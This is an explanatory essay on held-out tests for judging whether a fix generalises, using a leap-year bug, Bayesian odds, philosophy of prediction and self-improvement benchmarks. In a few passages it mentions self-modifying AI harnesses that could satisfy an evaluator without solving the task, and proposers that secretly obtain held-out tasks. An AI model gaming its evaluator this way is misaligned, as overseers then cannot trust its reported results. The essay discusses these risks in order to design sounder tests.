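# Held-out tests of whether a fix generalises

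## Fixes, the tasks used to develop them, and the tasks held back

A held-out test checks a fix on a task that the fix's developer has not seen. It is meant to show whether the fix removed the cause of a failure or only stopped the failure in the cases the developer was working on. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have long set aside part of their data for a similar purpose, to test a model on examples that were not used to fit it. A fix here is any change meant to remove a failure, such as a patch to a faulty program, a rewritten prompt for an AI agent, or a new way of training a model to correct a fault in its behaviour. The proposer is the person, conventional program or AI agent that develops the fix.

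Most fixes are developed by trial and error. Someone observes a failure and writes a task that reproduces it. The proposer of a fix then changes something, reruns that task along with any others at hand, and keeps the change if the results improve. Otherwise, the proposer drops the change and tries another. Development tasks are those whose results the proposer may use during this process.

Automated versions of the loop usually add a validation step. Without it, the loop keeps any change that raises the score on the development tasks, even if the change doesn't address the cause of the failure. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the work into diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying those that pass. They study the harness, meaning everything around a model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory and control flow.

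### A date check and three fixes

Suppose a booking program rejects 29 February 2024, a real date, because it checks each date against a table of month lengths that gives February 28 days in every year. Three proposers each offer a fix.

Fix A adds an exception that accepts 29 February 2024. Fix B gives February 29 days whenever the year is divisible by 4. Fix C applies the full calendar rule, under which a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. Thus 2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be.

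All three fixes pass the task that exposed the bug, so that result alone gives no reason to prefer fix C, and fix A is probably the quickest to write. Testing the fixes on four other dates shows how they differ.

| Date | Correct answer | Unrepaired program | Fix A | Fix B | Fix C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 (development task) | accept | wrong | right | right | right |
| 29 February 2028 | accept | wrong | wrong | right | right |
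| 29 February 2000 | accept | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 29 February 1900 | reject | right | right | wrong | right |
| 29 February 2100 | reject | right | right | wrong | right |

If a colleague withholds the last four dates from the proposers and uses them only to check what they submit, those dates are held-out tasks. The evaluator is the separate process that holds such tasks, runs the fix on them and returns a verdict. In this example a script of a few lines would do, provided the proposers cannot open it. Shah and Kathrotia ask for the same separation on a larger scale, with grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's workspace. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a harness that modifies itself could satisfy an evaluator without solving the intended task, and its experiments keep held-out feedback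 from the agents that rewrite the harness.

The date 29 February 1900 is a held-out task only as long as it isn't used to develop the fix. If the evaluator reports that fix B wrongly accepts the date, and the proposer responds by adding an exception for 1900, the date becomes a development task. Passing it is then no stronger evidence that the fix generalises than passing 2024 was.

### Overfitting and the gap

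A fix overfits when it improves results on the development tasks through features that other tasks with the same cause of failure do not share. Fix A overfits completely because it applies only to the date 29 February 2024. Fix B, which checks whether the year is divisible by 4, overfits less because it is wrong only for three out of every four century years.

Researchers in automatic program repair, who build tools that write patches without human help, define overfitting more sharply, without degrees. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) defines an overfitting patch as one that passes every test the developers supplied but fails as a general solution to the bug. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. By this definition, fixes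 A and B are both overfitting patches. Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to incomplete tests. A test suite stands in for a specification of the program, but it is generally too weak to determine the correct behaviour, as a test on a single date certainly is.

The gap is the score on development tasks minus the score on held-out tasks. Fix A scores 100% on the single development task and 50% on the four held-out dates, a gap of 50 percentage points. Fix B has the same gap, and fix C has none. The unrepaired program already gets two of the four held-out dates right, because it rejects every 29 February, including the two that do not exist. Neither A nor B therefore raised the held-out score. Fix A left all four answers unchanged, whereas fix B corrected two and made the other two wrong, a difference that shows only in the date-by-date results.

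### Choosing among fixes, and measuring the one chosen

Held-out tasks can serve two purposes, but the same tasks cannot serve both well. Suppose the colleague has all three fixes and must pick one. She tests them on 29 February 2028 and 29 February 2000. Fix A fails on both dates, so she rules it out. Fixes B and C pass on both, and she picks B because it is shorter.

She has used those two dates as a validation set, which is a set of held-out tasks used to choose among candidate fixes. Because she chose fix B for its high score on them, that perfect score is no longer an unbiased measure of the fix. To get one, she needs a final test set of held-out tasks that play no part in any choice and that she runs only after the fix is frozen. If 1900 and 2100 are her final test set, fix B's score falls from 100% on the validation set to zero on the test set.

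Machine learning authors use the names "validation set" and "test set" inconsistently. Some swap the two, and some call the validation set a development set, so how a set was used is a better guide than its label.

In their own experiment, Shah and Kathrotia split 60 Python bug-fixing tasks into 12 for the proposer to use in development, 8 for validation, and 40 held back until the end. Half of those 40 came from the same code repository and half from a different one. One proposed edit raised the number of turns the agent could take from 12 to 18. Accuracy rose sharply on the development tasks but fell on the validation tasks, so the validation step rejected the edit. The step worked as intended, although each of the eight validation tasks is worth 12.5 points, so the fall could reflect very little. The edit also exceeded a limit on computing cost and would have been rejected anyway.

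*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) offers a cleaner example of a final test set. It studies an automated loop that revises the code of embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. The loop ran for 15 rounds on 22 tasks and used five starting conditions per task for every decision to accept or combine revisions. The researchers ran each saved system on ten further starting conditions per task, or 220 trials for each round, only after all 15 rounds were over and the systems were frozen. These further conditions were not used to propose, accept or select anything. However, they belong to the same 22 tasks, so a good result on them is evidence that the revisions carry over to new starting conditions, but much weaker evidence that they carry over to new tasks.

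### Regression tests ask a different question

Software teams already rerun tests after every fix, but those tests may not show whether the fix generalises. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the foundation syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, distinguishes confirmation testing, which checks that the original defect is gone, from regression testing, which checks that the change did no harm elsewhere in the same component or in others connected to it.

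For the booking program, a regression suite might check that the program still accepts 15 March and still rejects 31 April. All three fixes would pass, even with thousands of March and April dates in the suite, because none of them changes how the program handles those months. Regression tests check that old behaviour survives, so a held-out test of the same failure is needed to check whether the new behaviour extends to cases the proposer did not see.

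Confirmation testing comes closer, but it can involve very little testing. ISTQB lists adding new tests for the changed code as one option, but allows that a team short of time or money may only repeat the steps that reproduced the failure. For the booking program, that means trying 29 February 2024 again, the one test on which all three fixes give the same result. New tests help more, though a proposer who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will write tests that assume it. ISTQB also notes that testers other than the author tend to find different defects because they do not share the author's assumptions.

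Coding benchmarks make the same distinction. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a benchmark drawn from real software projects, in which each task must include at least one test that fails before the human fix and passes after it. The benchmark labels these tests FAIL_TO_PASS. It uses PASS_TO_PASS for tests that pass both before and after the fix, which check that unrelated functions still work. Both labels describe only how a test behaved, so they don't show whether the proposer has seen it.

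Test labels such as PASS_TO_PASS can also mislead slightly. The unrepaired booking program correctly rejects 29 February 1900, but only by accident. The date is therefore a PASS_TO_PASS test and looks like a regression check, even though it depends on the leap-year rule as much as 2028 does, and it exposes fix B. A held-out set built only from cases that used to fail would have omitted it.

### Why automated proposers make the question pressing

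A programmer who meets the leap-year bug will usually remember that there is a calendar rule and look it up, and a current AI model can state the rule too. The trouble comes with failures that have no rule to look up, where the proposer finds a fix by trying many changes and keeping those that score well.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, published the results of letting a coding agent work for two days on the training of a small language model (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). The agent had one file it could edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time for each experiment. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. A search that large will probably turn up some changes that score well by luck or because of a peculiarity of the small model. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which the agent had not worked on, and its training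 ran 11% faster. This was in effect a held-out test. The result is reassuring, but it covers the 20 changes together and does not show which of them carried over. *RRSI* (2026) describes the general risk for harnesses, where repeatedly proposing and selecting changes on a finite set of tasks can raise the score on that set with no matching gain on unseen tasks.

In the simplest loops, the proposer sees only one score for each change, and fixes A, B and C would all get the same score. Many proposers now get more information. Shah and Kathrotia describe several that read full records of what the agent did on each task, and they cite experiments in which a proposer with only scores made little progress. Fuller records make it easier to find the real cause, but they also give the proposer more details of the development tasks to fit, and they have no information about dates that nobody tried.

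Instead of running a held-out test, one can read the fix. Anyone who reads fix A will see that it names a single date, but people sometimes disagree about patches that are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues describe one bug for which three repair tools produced the same patch. The developers of the first tool had judged it correct, those of the second had judged it overfitting, and those of the third could not say. Outside experts called it overfitting, but after exchanging emails, the second and third groups agreed that it was correct. There can also be too many patches to judge by hand. A single earlier experiment left more than 66,000 that passed their tests.

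In ordinary software work, too, humans are reviewing a smaller share of changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed code changes) was 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. This is one company, and an unusually keen adopter, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also finds less human review in open-source AI research code as signs of automation increase. Among people who run fleets of coding agents, the share of changes reviewed by another human fell from about half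 in early 2024 to below 30%.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers to see whether using AI to review code is linked to having less difficulty with the volume of reviews. The results do not support the idea that AI review removes the problem. However, the survey data are correlations, and heavy volume may itself lead teams to adopt AI review.

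None of this proves that the unread changes are bad. He and colleagues found that the share of changes later reversed and the rate of follow-up fixes both stayed flat. They describe both as coarse measures that miss many defects. For example, Fix B from the leap-year example could stay in the booking program for decades without anyone reversing it, because it gives the right answer for every date from 1 March 1900 to 28 February 2100.

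## Why passing a held-out task is evidence about the cause

Reviewers who cannot read every fix have to judge many of them by their test results. A causal fix, which removes the cause of the failure, and an overfitted fix can both pass every development task. The overfitted fix is much less likely to also pass a related task that its proposer has never seen, so passing such a task is evidence that a fix is causal.

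### What a pass does to the odds

Under a rule known as the law of likelihood, a result supports one hypothesis over another if the result is more probable under the first than under the second. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) credits the rule to the philosopher Ian Hacking and describes it as the assumption from which nearly all critics of standard significance tests begin. Here the two hypotheses are that the fix is causal and that it is overfitted. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change:

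odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a causal fix passes ÷ chance that an overfitted fix passes)

A pass on a development task barely changes the odds that a fix addresses the cause, because the proposer has already dropped every version that failed the task. The likelihood ratio is about 1. It can be slightly lower, since a proposer who fits the task directly can make sure of passing it, while a sound repair may fail because of an unrelated defect in the same task.

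Suppose that the evaluator has a related task that the proposer has not seen, and initially thinks the fix is equally likely to be causal or overfitted. Suppose also that a causal fix would pass with probability 0.9 and an overfitted one with probability 0.2. A causal fix can fail because the held-out task may contain a second fault that the fix was never meant to remove. An overfitted fix can pass by luck, or because the unrepaired program already handled that case correctly, as the booking program did with 29 February 1900. A pass is 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the fix is causal, so even odds become 4.5 to 1, and the probability that the fix is causal rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. A failure is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 times as likely if the fix is overfitted, so with these numbers it shifts the odds further than a pass does, and the probability that the fix is causal drops from 0.5 to about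 0.11.

If the held-out task is nearly a copy of the development task, an overfitted fix will probably pass it too. Suppose a fix that addresses the cause has a 0.9 chance of passing and an overfitted fix has a 0.8 chance. A pass then raises the probability that the fix addresses the cause from 0.5 to only about 0.53, even though the proposer never saw the task.

| Task | Causal fix passes | Overfitted fix passes | Probability of a causal fix after a pass | After a failure |
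|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development task | about 1 | about 1 | 0.50 | (almost never happens) |
| Near-copy, held out | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Related task, held out | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Hard related task, held out | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The last row describes a task so hard that even a causal fix usually fails it. A pass is then strong evidence, but a failure is weak evidence because most fixes of either kind fail.

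All these chances are invented. In practice, the chance that an overfitted fix passes is probably the hardest to know, and it has the most effect on how much evidence a pass provides. One rough way to estimate it is to write a few overfitted fixes on purpose and run them on the held-out task. If half of them pass, a pass by the real fix raises the chance that it isn't overfitted from 0.5 to only about 0.64.

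A second held-out task can help a great deal. Two passes at 4.5 to 1 multiply to about 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95. But the multiplication is valid only if passing the first task doesn't make an overfitted fix more likely to pass the second. The unrepaired booking program correctly rejects 29 February in both 1900 and 2100, but for the same bad reason, so testing the second date after the first adds no evidence.

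### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued over a very similar question since at least the 1840s. A theory accommodates an observation if its author designed it to fit that observation, and predicts the observation if it fits without being designed to. In these terms, passing a development task is accommodation and passing a held-out task is prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early dispute between William Whewell, who held that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that such successes should impress only the ignorant.

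Early accounts treated an observation as a prediction only if it came after the theory. Most philosophers now ask whether the theorist used the observation in building the theory, and they call an unused observation "use-novel". Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the example of the drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about it well before Einstein, but many people credit him with predicting it because he seems not to have used it in building general relativity. Similarly, a five-year-old bug report can serve as a held-out task as long as the proposer has not used it.

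The philosopher Patrick Maher offered a thought experiment in favour of prediction. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the apparently random results, then predicts heads for the hundredth. Another person names all 100 results before the first toss, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Only the second person's forecast for the hundredth toss seems worth much. Someone guessing would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so it is far more probable that the second person has a reliable method, even if such methods are extremely rare.

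This is the likelihood argument with a very large ratio, applied to the method behind the forecast. Similarly, a held-out pass can be evidence about the proposer as well as the fix. If a loop's fixes keep passing tasks it could not have fitted, its next fix should get a higher starting probability.

Marc Lange, another philosopher, changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. The person who watched the tosses is then about as believable as the person who predicted them, since anyone can see the pattern. Lange's explanation is that a random-looking sequence is probably an "arbitrary conjunction", a set of claims in which confirming one gives no support to the rest. A fix that consists of many separate exceptions has the same structure. Evidence that one exception works gives the evaluator no reason to expect success in a case that no exception covers.

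Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, tie the value of prediction to overfitting. They suggest that accommodation is a poor method only when a scientist fails to guard against overfitting. In their example, two scientists end up with the same data. Penny Predictor forms her theory from the first part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, whereas Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes hers.

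Whether Penny's theory deserves more trust depends on what else is known. If both women propose the same theory, the way each of them reached it makes no difference. If the theories differ but an observer can score each one for overfitting, the scores are enough. Hitchcock and Sober use the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

score = log(probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

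Suppose Annie's curve has six adjustable parameters and a log probability of −18, while Penny's has two and a log probability of −20. Annie's curve fits the existing data better, but subtracting the number of parameters from each log probability gives −24 for her curve and −22 for Penny's, so Penny's should predict better. An observer who can do this calculation does not also need to know that Penny predicted some of the data. But an observer who does not know what the theories are, or how Annie and Penny arrived at them, can treat Penny's successful prediction as a sign that she did not overfit.

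Fixes usually resemble this last case. A code patch or a rewritten prompt has no agreed number of adjustable parameters, and the proposer may have tried hundreds of versions without keeping a record.

In John Worrall's account, what a piece of evidence supports depends on what it was needed for. His example is the wave theory of light, which does not by itself give the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate that wavelength from the light and dark bands that appear when the light passes through two slits. The bands then support the version of the theory with that wavelength filled in, but only if there is independent evidence for the wave theory. If the same wavelength gives the right answer in a different experiment, such as one with a single slit, the result supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

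A fix can be adjusted to fit the development tasks even if it is based on the wrong cause. Suppose an AI agent sometimes deletes the wrong file, and a proposer makes it ask for confirmation before deleting any file above a certain size, set just low enough to catch every wrong deletion in the development tasks. Catching those deletions is no evidence that file size has anything to do with the failure, because some size limit would have caught them whatever the cause was. A held-out task with a different wrong deletion can provide evidence against the link to file size, because the limit is already fixed.

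### Whether it matters who saw the task

Some philosophers deny that prediction has any special value. John Maynard Keynes called this value "altogether imaginary", and Colin Howson later developed the argument that a theory's content is fixed, so a given fact either contradicts it or does not, no matter when the theorist learned of the fact. Dellsén notes that current accounts of justification appeal to things like perception and coherence, and none includes facts about how someone came up with a hypothesis.

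Keynes also argued that prediction seems special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, which adds to the support from the data. In the calculation above, that other reason raises the starting odds. If the proposer has traced the failure to a particular line of code, the fix might deserve a starting probability of 0.8, and a held-out pass at 4.5 to 1 then raises it to about 0.95. If the fix came out of a blind search and starts at 0.1, the same pass raises it only to about 0.33, so the fix is still probably overfitted.

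The objection seems right about the fix itself. If two proposers submit identical patches and only one proposer has seen the held-out tasks, the patches are equally good. But the evaluator has to infer from the results whether either patch is good.

Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then publicly predicts the result she already has. They suggest that a natural explanation of what is wrong with this is that she pretends to have more support for her theory than she does. In a held-out test, her counterpart is a proposer who has secretly obtained the held-out tasks.

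Secrecy matters in the likelihood argument because it makes an overfitted fix less likely to pass. The 0.2 chance of such a pass assumed that the proposer could not fit the task. If the proposer had the task and worked on it, the chance is close to 1. Even the suspicion of a leak weakens the evidence. If the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposer saw the task, the chance that an overfitted fix passes becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44. A pass then raises a prior of 0.5 to about 0.67 instead of 0.82.

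Philosophers call this kind of position weak predictivism. It holds that prediction matters only as a sign of something else that has value of its own, such as a reliable method or the absence of overfitting. Worrall is also a weak predictivist in this sense. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that Maher's account is a less well formulated version of his own.

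A proposer can overfit without being dishonest. Peter Lipton pointed out that scientists trying to accommodate an awkward result may "fudge" a theory without noticing. The phlogiston theory, for example, held that substances give off phlogiston as they burn. Some substances turned out to gain weight when burned, so defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A scientist who makes such an adjustment may sincerely think it fits well with everything else, but colleagues who know it was made to accommodate a result can take that as a warning.

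Douglas and Magnus accept that prediction might be worth much less to someone with a complete view of a theory and its evidence. They reply that scientists never have such a view, and that testing a prediction produces new evidence anyway. Both points apply to fixes. Even an evaluator who has read a patch and thinks it sound gets a new result from the test.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own, because nobody can have doctored existing data to support a hypothesis that came later. In a held-out test, the equivalent risk is that an evaluator who has seen the fix writes tasks that it happens to pass. It is safer to write the tasks before the fix exists, which prevents this, and to keep them from the proposer, who could otherwise fit the fix to them.

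### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that novelty appeals to people mainly because they want severe tests. A test of a claim is severe to the extent that the claim would probably fail it if the claim were false. *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) states the underlying principle that people who have done little or nothing to rule out the ways a claim may be false have no evidence for it, even if it has "passed" a test. A held-out task tests a fix more severely when an overfitted fix is less likely to pass it. The test is fairly severe if that chance is 0.2, but not if the held-out task is a near-copy and the chance is 0.8.

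So keeping a task secret does not make it a severe test. Secrecy is not always necessary either, because novelty and severity do not always go together, as Mayo (1996) argues in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*. In one of her examples, someone averages the SAT scores of a class and hypothesises that the result is the class's average score. The hypothesis comes entirely from the data that support it, but it could hardly fit those data if it were false. The same is true of some fixes. If a shop's website shows the wrong price for a lamp and a proposer copies the right one from the price list, the fix does not need to be tested on a held-out lamp.

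With one fix and one task, the likelihood argument and the severity argument agree, because both depend on how easily an overfitted fix could pass. They can disagree when a loop keeps submitting fixes until one passes. The likelihood ratio for that fix is the same however many others failed before it. But a long enough search would probably have produced a pass even if every fix was overfitted, so by Mayo's standard the search as a whole was not a severe test. She makes the same criticism of a study that compared many infant training experiences with later personality traits, where some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

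Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo uses one definition of severity for the SAT scores and another for the infant study. She accepts that there are two versions but says they express a single idea.

Mayo (2025) discusses critics with a more basic objection, that severity should play no part in inference. They appeal to the likelihood principle, on which only the probabilities of the data actually observed matter. This disagreement may matter less for held-out tests than it seems to, because someone who accepts the likelihood principle can still give a fix from a blind search a low starting probability, and so also be unconvinced by a single pass.

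### Causes that hold in new surroundings

Neither argument explains why removing the cause of a failure should help with a held-out task. One answer comes from statistics. A cause tends to keep its effect when the surroundings change, while a mere correlation may not, and researchers have used this difference to find causes.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this idea into a procedure. A researcher wants to know which of several measured variables directly cause a target variable, and has data from more than one environment, such as ordinary observations and an experiment that disturbed some of the variables. In the linear version, the target Y depends on its direct causes X as

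Y = μ + γX + ε

where μ is a constant, γ holds the strength of each cause, and ε is random error. The disturbances may change X in any way. As long as none of them acts directly on Y, then γ and the distribution of ε stay the same in every environment.

The researcher tests every possible set of variables and discards those whose relation to Y changes between environments. The true set of causes will probably remain, but other sets may too, so the researcher identifies as causes only the variables that belong to every remaining set. If each test wrongly discards a stable set at most 5% of the time, this procedure identifies a false cause at most 5% of the time.

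Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more in the experiments than in ordinary observations, but they no longer found a significant difference once they accounted for a second gene's activity. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause, though another set of variables might pass the same test.

With only one environment, the procedure identifies no causes, because an unstable relation can't be detected unless the surroundings change. A proposer working from a development task is in much the same position. Adding environments can increase the number of identifiable causes but never reduce it, and strong, varied disturbances help most. A held-out task acts as a second environment for the fix, though a near-copy of the development task is barely a new environment.

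This is only an analogy, and the 5% guarantee depends on the statistical procedure's assumptions, so it does not carry over to a patch that has passed a few tests. But the analogy does show two ways a held-out test can mislead. First, a non-causal relation can look stable if none of the environments disturbs it, as fix B's leap-year rule does until someone tests a year such as 1900. Second, a causal fix may fail the held-out task if the failure there has a different cause from the one in the development task.

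Scarce data also have opposite effects in the two settings. In the procedure, weak tests reject few sets of variables, so fewer variables appear in every remaining set and the researcher names fewer causes. With few held-out tasks, more overfitted fixes pass, and an evaluator who treats every pass as proof will accept more of them. A more cautious evaluator could borrow the procedure's last step and, when two different fixes pass every held-out task, treat the results as evidence only for what the fixes have in common.

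### Suppressed symptoms, and fixes that can do without the test

A fix can pass held-out tasks of every kind and still leave the cause in place. Suppose a program crashes on some files because it misreads the number that gives each record's length. A proposer adds code that catches any error and carries on. The program no longer crashes on the development files or on any held-out file, however different. But it still misreads the number and may now save the wrong data without warning.

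Similarly, if a model invents references, a developer might train it to give none at all. The model would then pass every held-out question on which the evaluator counts only invented references. Neither fix is overfitted in the usual sense, because the improvement extends to new cases. But each fix suppresses a broad range of behaviour, including some that people wanted. In Peters and colleagues' terms, it acts directly on the target, the one kind of intervention their assumption rules out.

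The earlier calculation left out fixes that only suppress the symptom. Suppose the evaluator gives a probability of 0.4 to a causal fix, 0.4 to an overfitted one and 0.2 to one that suppresses the symptom. Suppose also that their chances of passing the held-out task are 0.9, 0.2 and 1, respectively. After a pass, the probabilities are about 0.56, 0.13 and 0.31. The pass makes overfitting much less likely but suppression more likely.

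A different task, such as a question that calls for a real, well-known reference, distinguishes a causal fix from suppression. If a causal or overfitted fix passes it with probability 0.9 and a suppressing fix with probability 0.1, a second pass changes the probabilities to about 0.78 for a causal fix, 0.17 for an overfitted fix and 0.05 for a suppressing fix. An ordinary regression test could serve as this task, and it need not be secret unless the proposer is likely to make an exception for it.

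Sometimes the evaluator can check directly whether a fix is right. An evaluator who understands exactly how a fix works may learn little from a held-out pass, just as Hitchcock and Sober's observer can ignore who predicted what once the scores are known. For example, the pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, so checking a leap-year function on 400 consecutive years, and confirming that its code repeats in the same way, shows that it is correct for every year without any held-out dates.

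A formal proof can establish that code meets a written specification on every possible input, even when there are too many to test. But the specification itself may be wrong. If it defines every fourth year as a leap year, someone can prove that a wrong fix meets it, and checking a held-out date against a reliable calendar could still expose the mistake.

Reading a fix is less dependable than proving it correct, and the repair researchers disagreed about the same patch after reading it. Reading is even harder when the fix is a new way of training a model. The training instructions may be short and clear, but they change a very large number of weights, and nobody can check those changes the way a programmer checks a few lines of code. The evaluator therefore has to rely much more on tests of the model's behaviour.

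## Choosing a held-out task that shares the cause

Passing a near-copy of a development task is only weak evidence that a fix generalises. A held-out task must therefore differ from the development tasks in everything the proposer could have fitted, but the unrepaired system must fail it for the same reason that it fails the development tasks.

These requirements conflict, since the easiest way to be sure that two tasks share a cause is to make them nearly identical. *EvoAgentBench* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tension in testing agents that learn from their own past work. The test tasks must be close enough to earlier ones for some lesson to carry over, but different enough that remembered answers do not help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used similar criteria, "same mechanism" and "different distribution", to choose the held-out benchmarks for *Automated Researchers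 Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents developed training methods to correct faults in models.

### When one requirement is missing

If the program fails the held-out task for another reason, it will still fail after a sound fix. Suppose the booking program also cannot read years written with two digits. A booking for 29/2/28 involves a leap day, but fixes A and C both fail on it, so the result does not help to choose between them.

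Sometimes the mismatch is in the grading. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The researchers inspected the new tests by hand and corrected those for 53 tasks, which depended on details of the reference patch and so could reject a different but valid fix. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) includes a checklist for finding such problems. It flags tests that expect a name or error message found only in the original patch, cover unrelated parts of the program, or need unrelated changes included in the original patch.

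An overfitted fix will pass a held-out task that is too similar to the original. For example, a booking for 29 February 2024 by another customer is technically a new task, and fix A passes it. The customer's name is different, but no plausible fix for this bug would depend on it. The evaluator therefore has to consider which shortcuts a proposer might have taken, and choose a task on which those shortcuts give the wrong answer.

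### What each held-out date rules out

A fourth fix for the booking program, fix D, treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year except century years. Many people remember only this much of the leap-year rule. Fix D differs from fix C, the full calendar rule, only in years divisible by 400.

| Held-out task | What differs from the development task | Fixes that fail | Fixes that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
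| 29 February 2024, another customer | the name | none | A, B, C, D |
| 29 February 2028 | the year | A | B, C, D |
| 29 February 1900 | a century year, not a leap year | B | A, C, D |
| 29 February 2000 | a century year that is a leap year | A, D | B, C |

Fix A gives the wrong answer for the year 2028, while the other three fixes give the right one. Only one of fixes B and C gives the right answer for 1900. Fix A also gets 1900 right, but only by accident.

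A held-out task rules out only the shortcuts that give a wrong answer on it. Fixes B, C and D would all pass a test of every ordinary leap year from 2028 to 2096. An evaluator who tested 2028 and 1900 would rule out A and B but could still accept D. Testing 1900 and 2000 would leave only fix C, though an evaluator who had not thought of fix D might see no reason to include 2000.

In more complicated programs, nobody can list all the plausible shortcuts in advance, so one option is to vary the tasks in several ways at once. *SWE-bench Science* (2026), which tests repairs to scientific software, uses hidden checks that change the amount of data, the order of the inputs and the parameters at the edge of their allowed range. A patch that fits only the public example will probably fail at least one of these checks.

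### Five degrees of distance

Evaluators can also choose how far the held-out tasks are from the development tasks. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used five distances in *SelfImprove-Bench* to test agents that revise their own prompts, memories and code. They count a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on tasks the agent did not use while revising itself, and as "task fitting" to the extent that it is confined to the training tasks.

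The benchmark has six games, two for each of three capabilities. Farm, which involves scheduling crops, and Combat, which involves card battles, test planning. Sweepmine, a version of Minesweeper, and Hero, a text adventure with hidden rules, test reasoning. MC, which involves gathering resources in Minecraft, and Astray, a maze, test exploration. For the planning and reasoning games, a program generates new instances at a chosen difficulty. Sweepmine boards, for example, range from 5 by 5 with 3 mines to 9 by 9 with 15.

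Xu and colleagues compared three self-improvement methods while keeping the underlying model fixed. ACE maintains a written playbook of advice, AHE revises the agent's prompts, tools and other parts of its harness, and HyperAgents uses an improver to rewrite the agent's code. They tested all three methods on six games at each of the first four levels, giving 18 method-game pairs per level. They tested only HyperAgents at the last level.

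| Level | Tasks used for the comparison | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | instances the agent had already met | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | new instances at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | the other game testing the same capability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | games testing a different capability | 5 of 8 |

Apart from G0, the table roughly follows the expected pattern of fewer gains on more distant tasks. G0 is not a held-out test, since the agent has already seen those instances. It also compares an agent partway through refinement with the version that first saw the task, whereas the other levels compare the final agent with the initial one. The eight declines at G0 may mean that later revisions sometimes undo earlier gains.

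To compare gains across games, Xu and colleagues calculate the headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (reference score − score before)

On new instances of Hero, for example, AHE's score rose from 0.097 to 0.526. The reference score is 1, so the gain of 0.429 was 47.5% of the possible 0.903.

These percentages are easy to misread. HyperAgents closed 100% of the headroom on new Farm instances, but the reference score there works out at 1.179, which is its own final score. The 100% therefore means that it did best of the three methods, not that it played perfectly. The formula also exaggerates changes when the initial score is close to the reference. AHE's score on replayed MC tasks fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which the index recorded as a loss of 179% because AHE had less than 0.1 left to gain.

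Xu and colleagues report that rankings reversed on harder instances. On Farm, HyperAgents finished ahead of AHE on new instances at the original difficulty, by 1.179 to 1.080, but behind it on harder ones, by 0.942 to 1.069. But AHE had started at 1.073 on the harder instances and got slightly worse, while HyperAgents had improved from 0.857. Judging by the final scores alone would credit AHE's refinements with an advantage that its initial agent already had. If we rank the methods by their gains instead, the order changes between G1 and G2 only on MC and Astray.

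Those two games also provide the least evidence, because each has only five fixed evaluation tasks. When HyperAgents refined an agent on MC and tested it on Astray, the average score fell from 0.4 to 0.2, and a single task could account for the whole drop.

The results for the two reasoning games show why a shared label is not enough to establish a shared cause. All three methods improved on Sweepmine after refinement on Hero, but none improved on Hero after refinement on Sweepmine. The scores in the second case fell by less than 0.03, which is probably too little to conclude that the refinements did harm. HyperAgents' refinements on Hero raised its Sweepmine score from 0.086 to 0.264 but did not improve its score on new instances of Hero, so it is hard to attribute the Sweepmine gain to removing whatever caused the failures in Hero.

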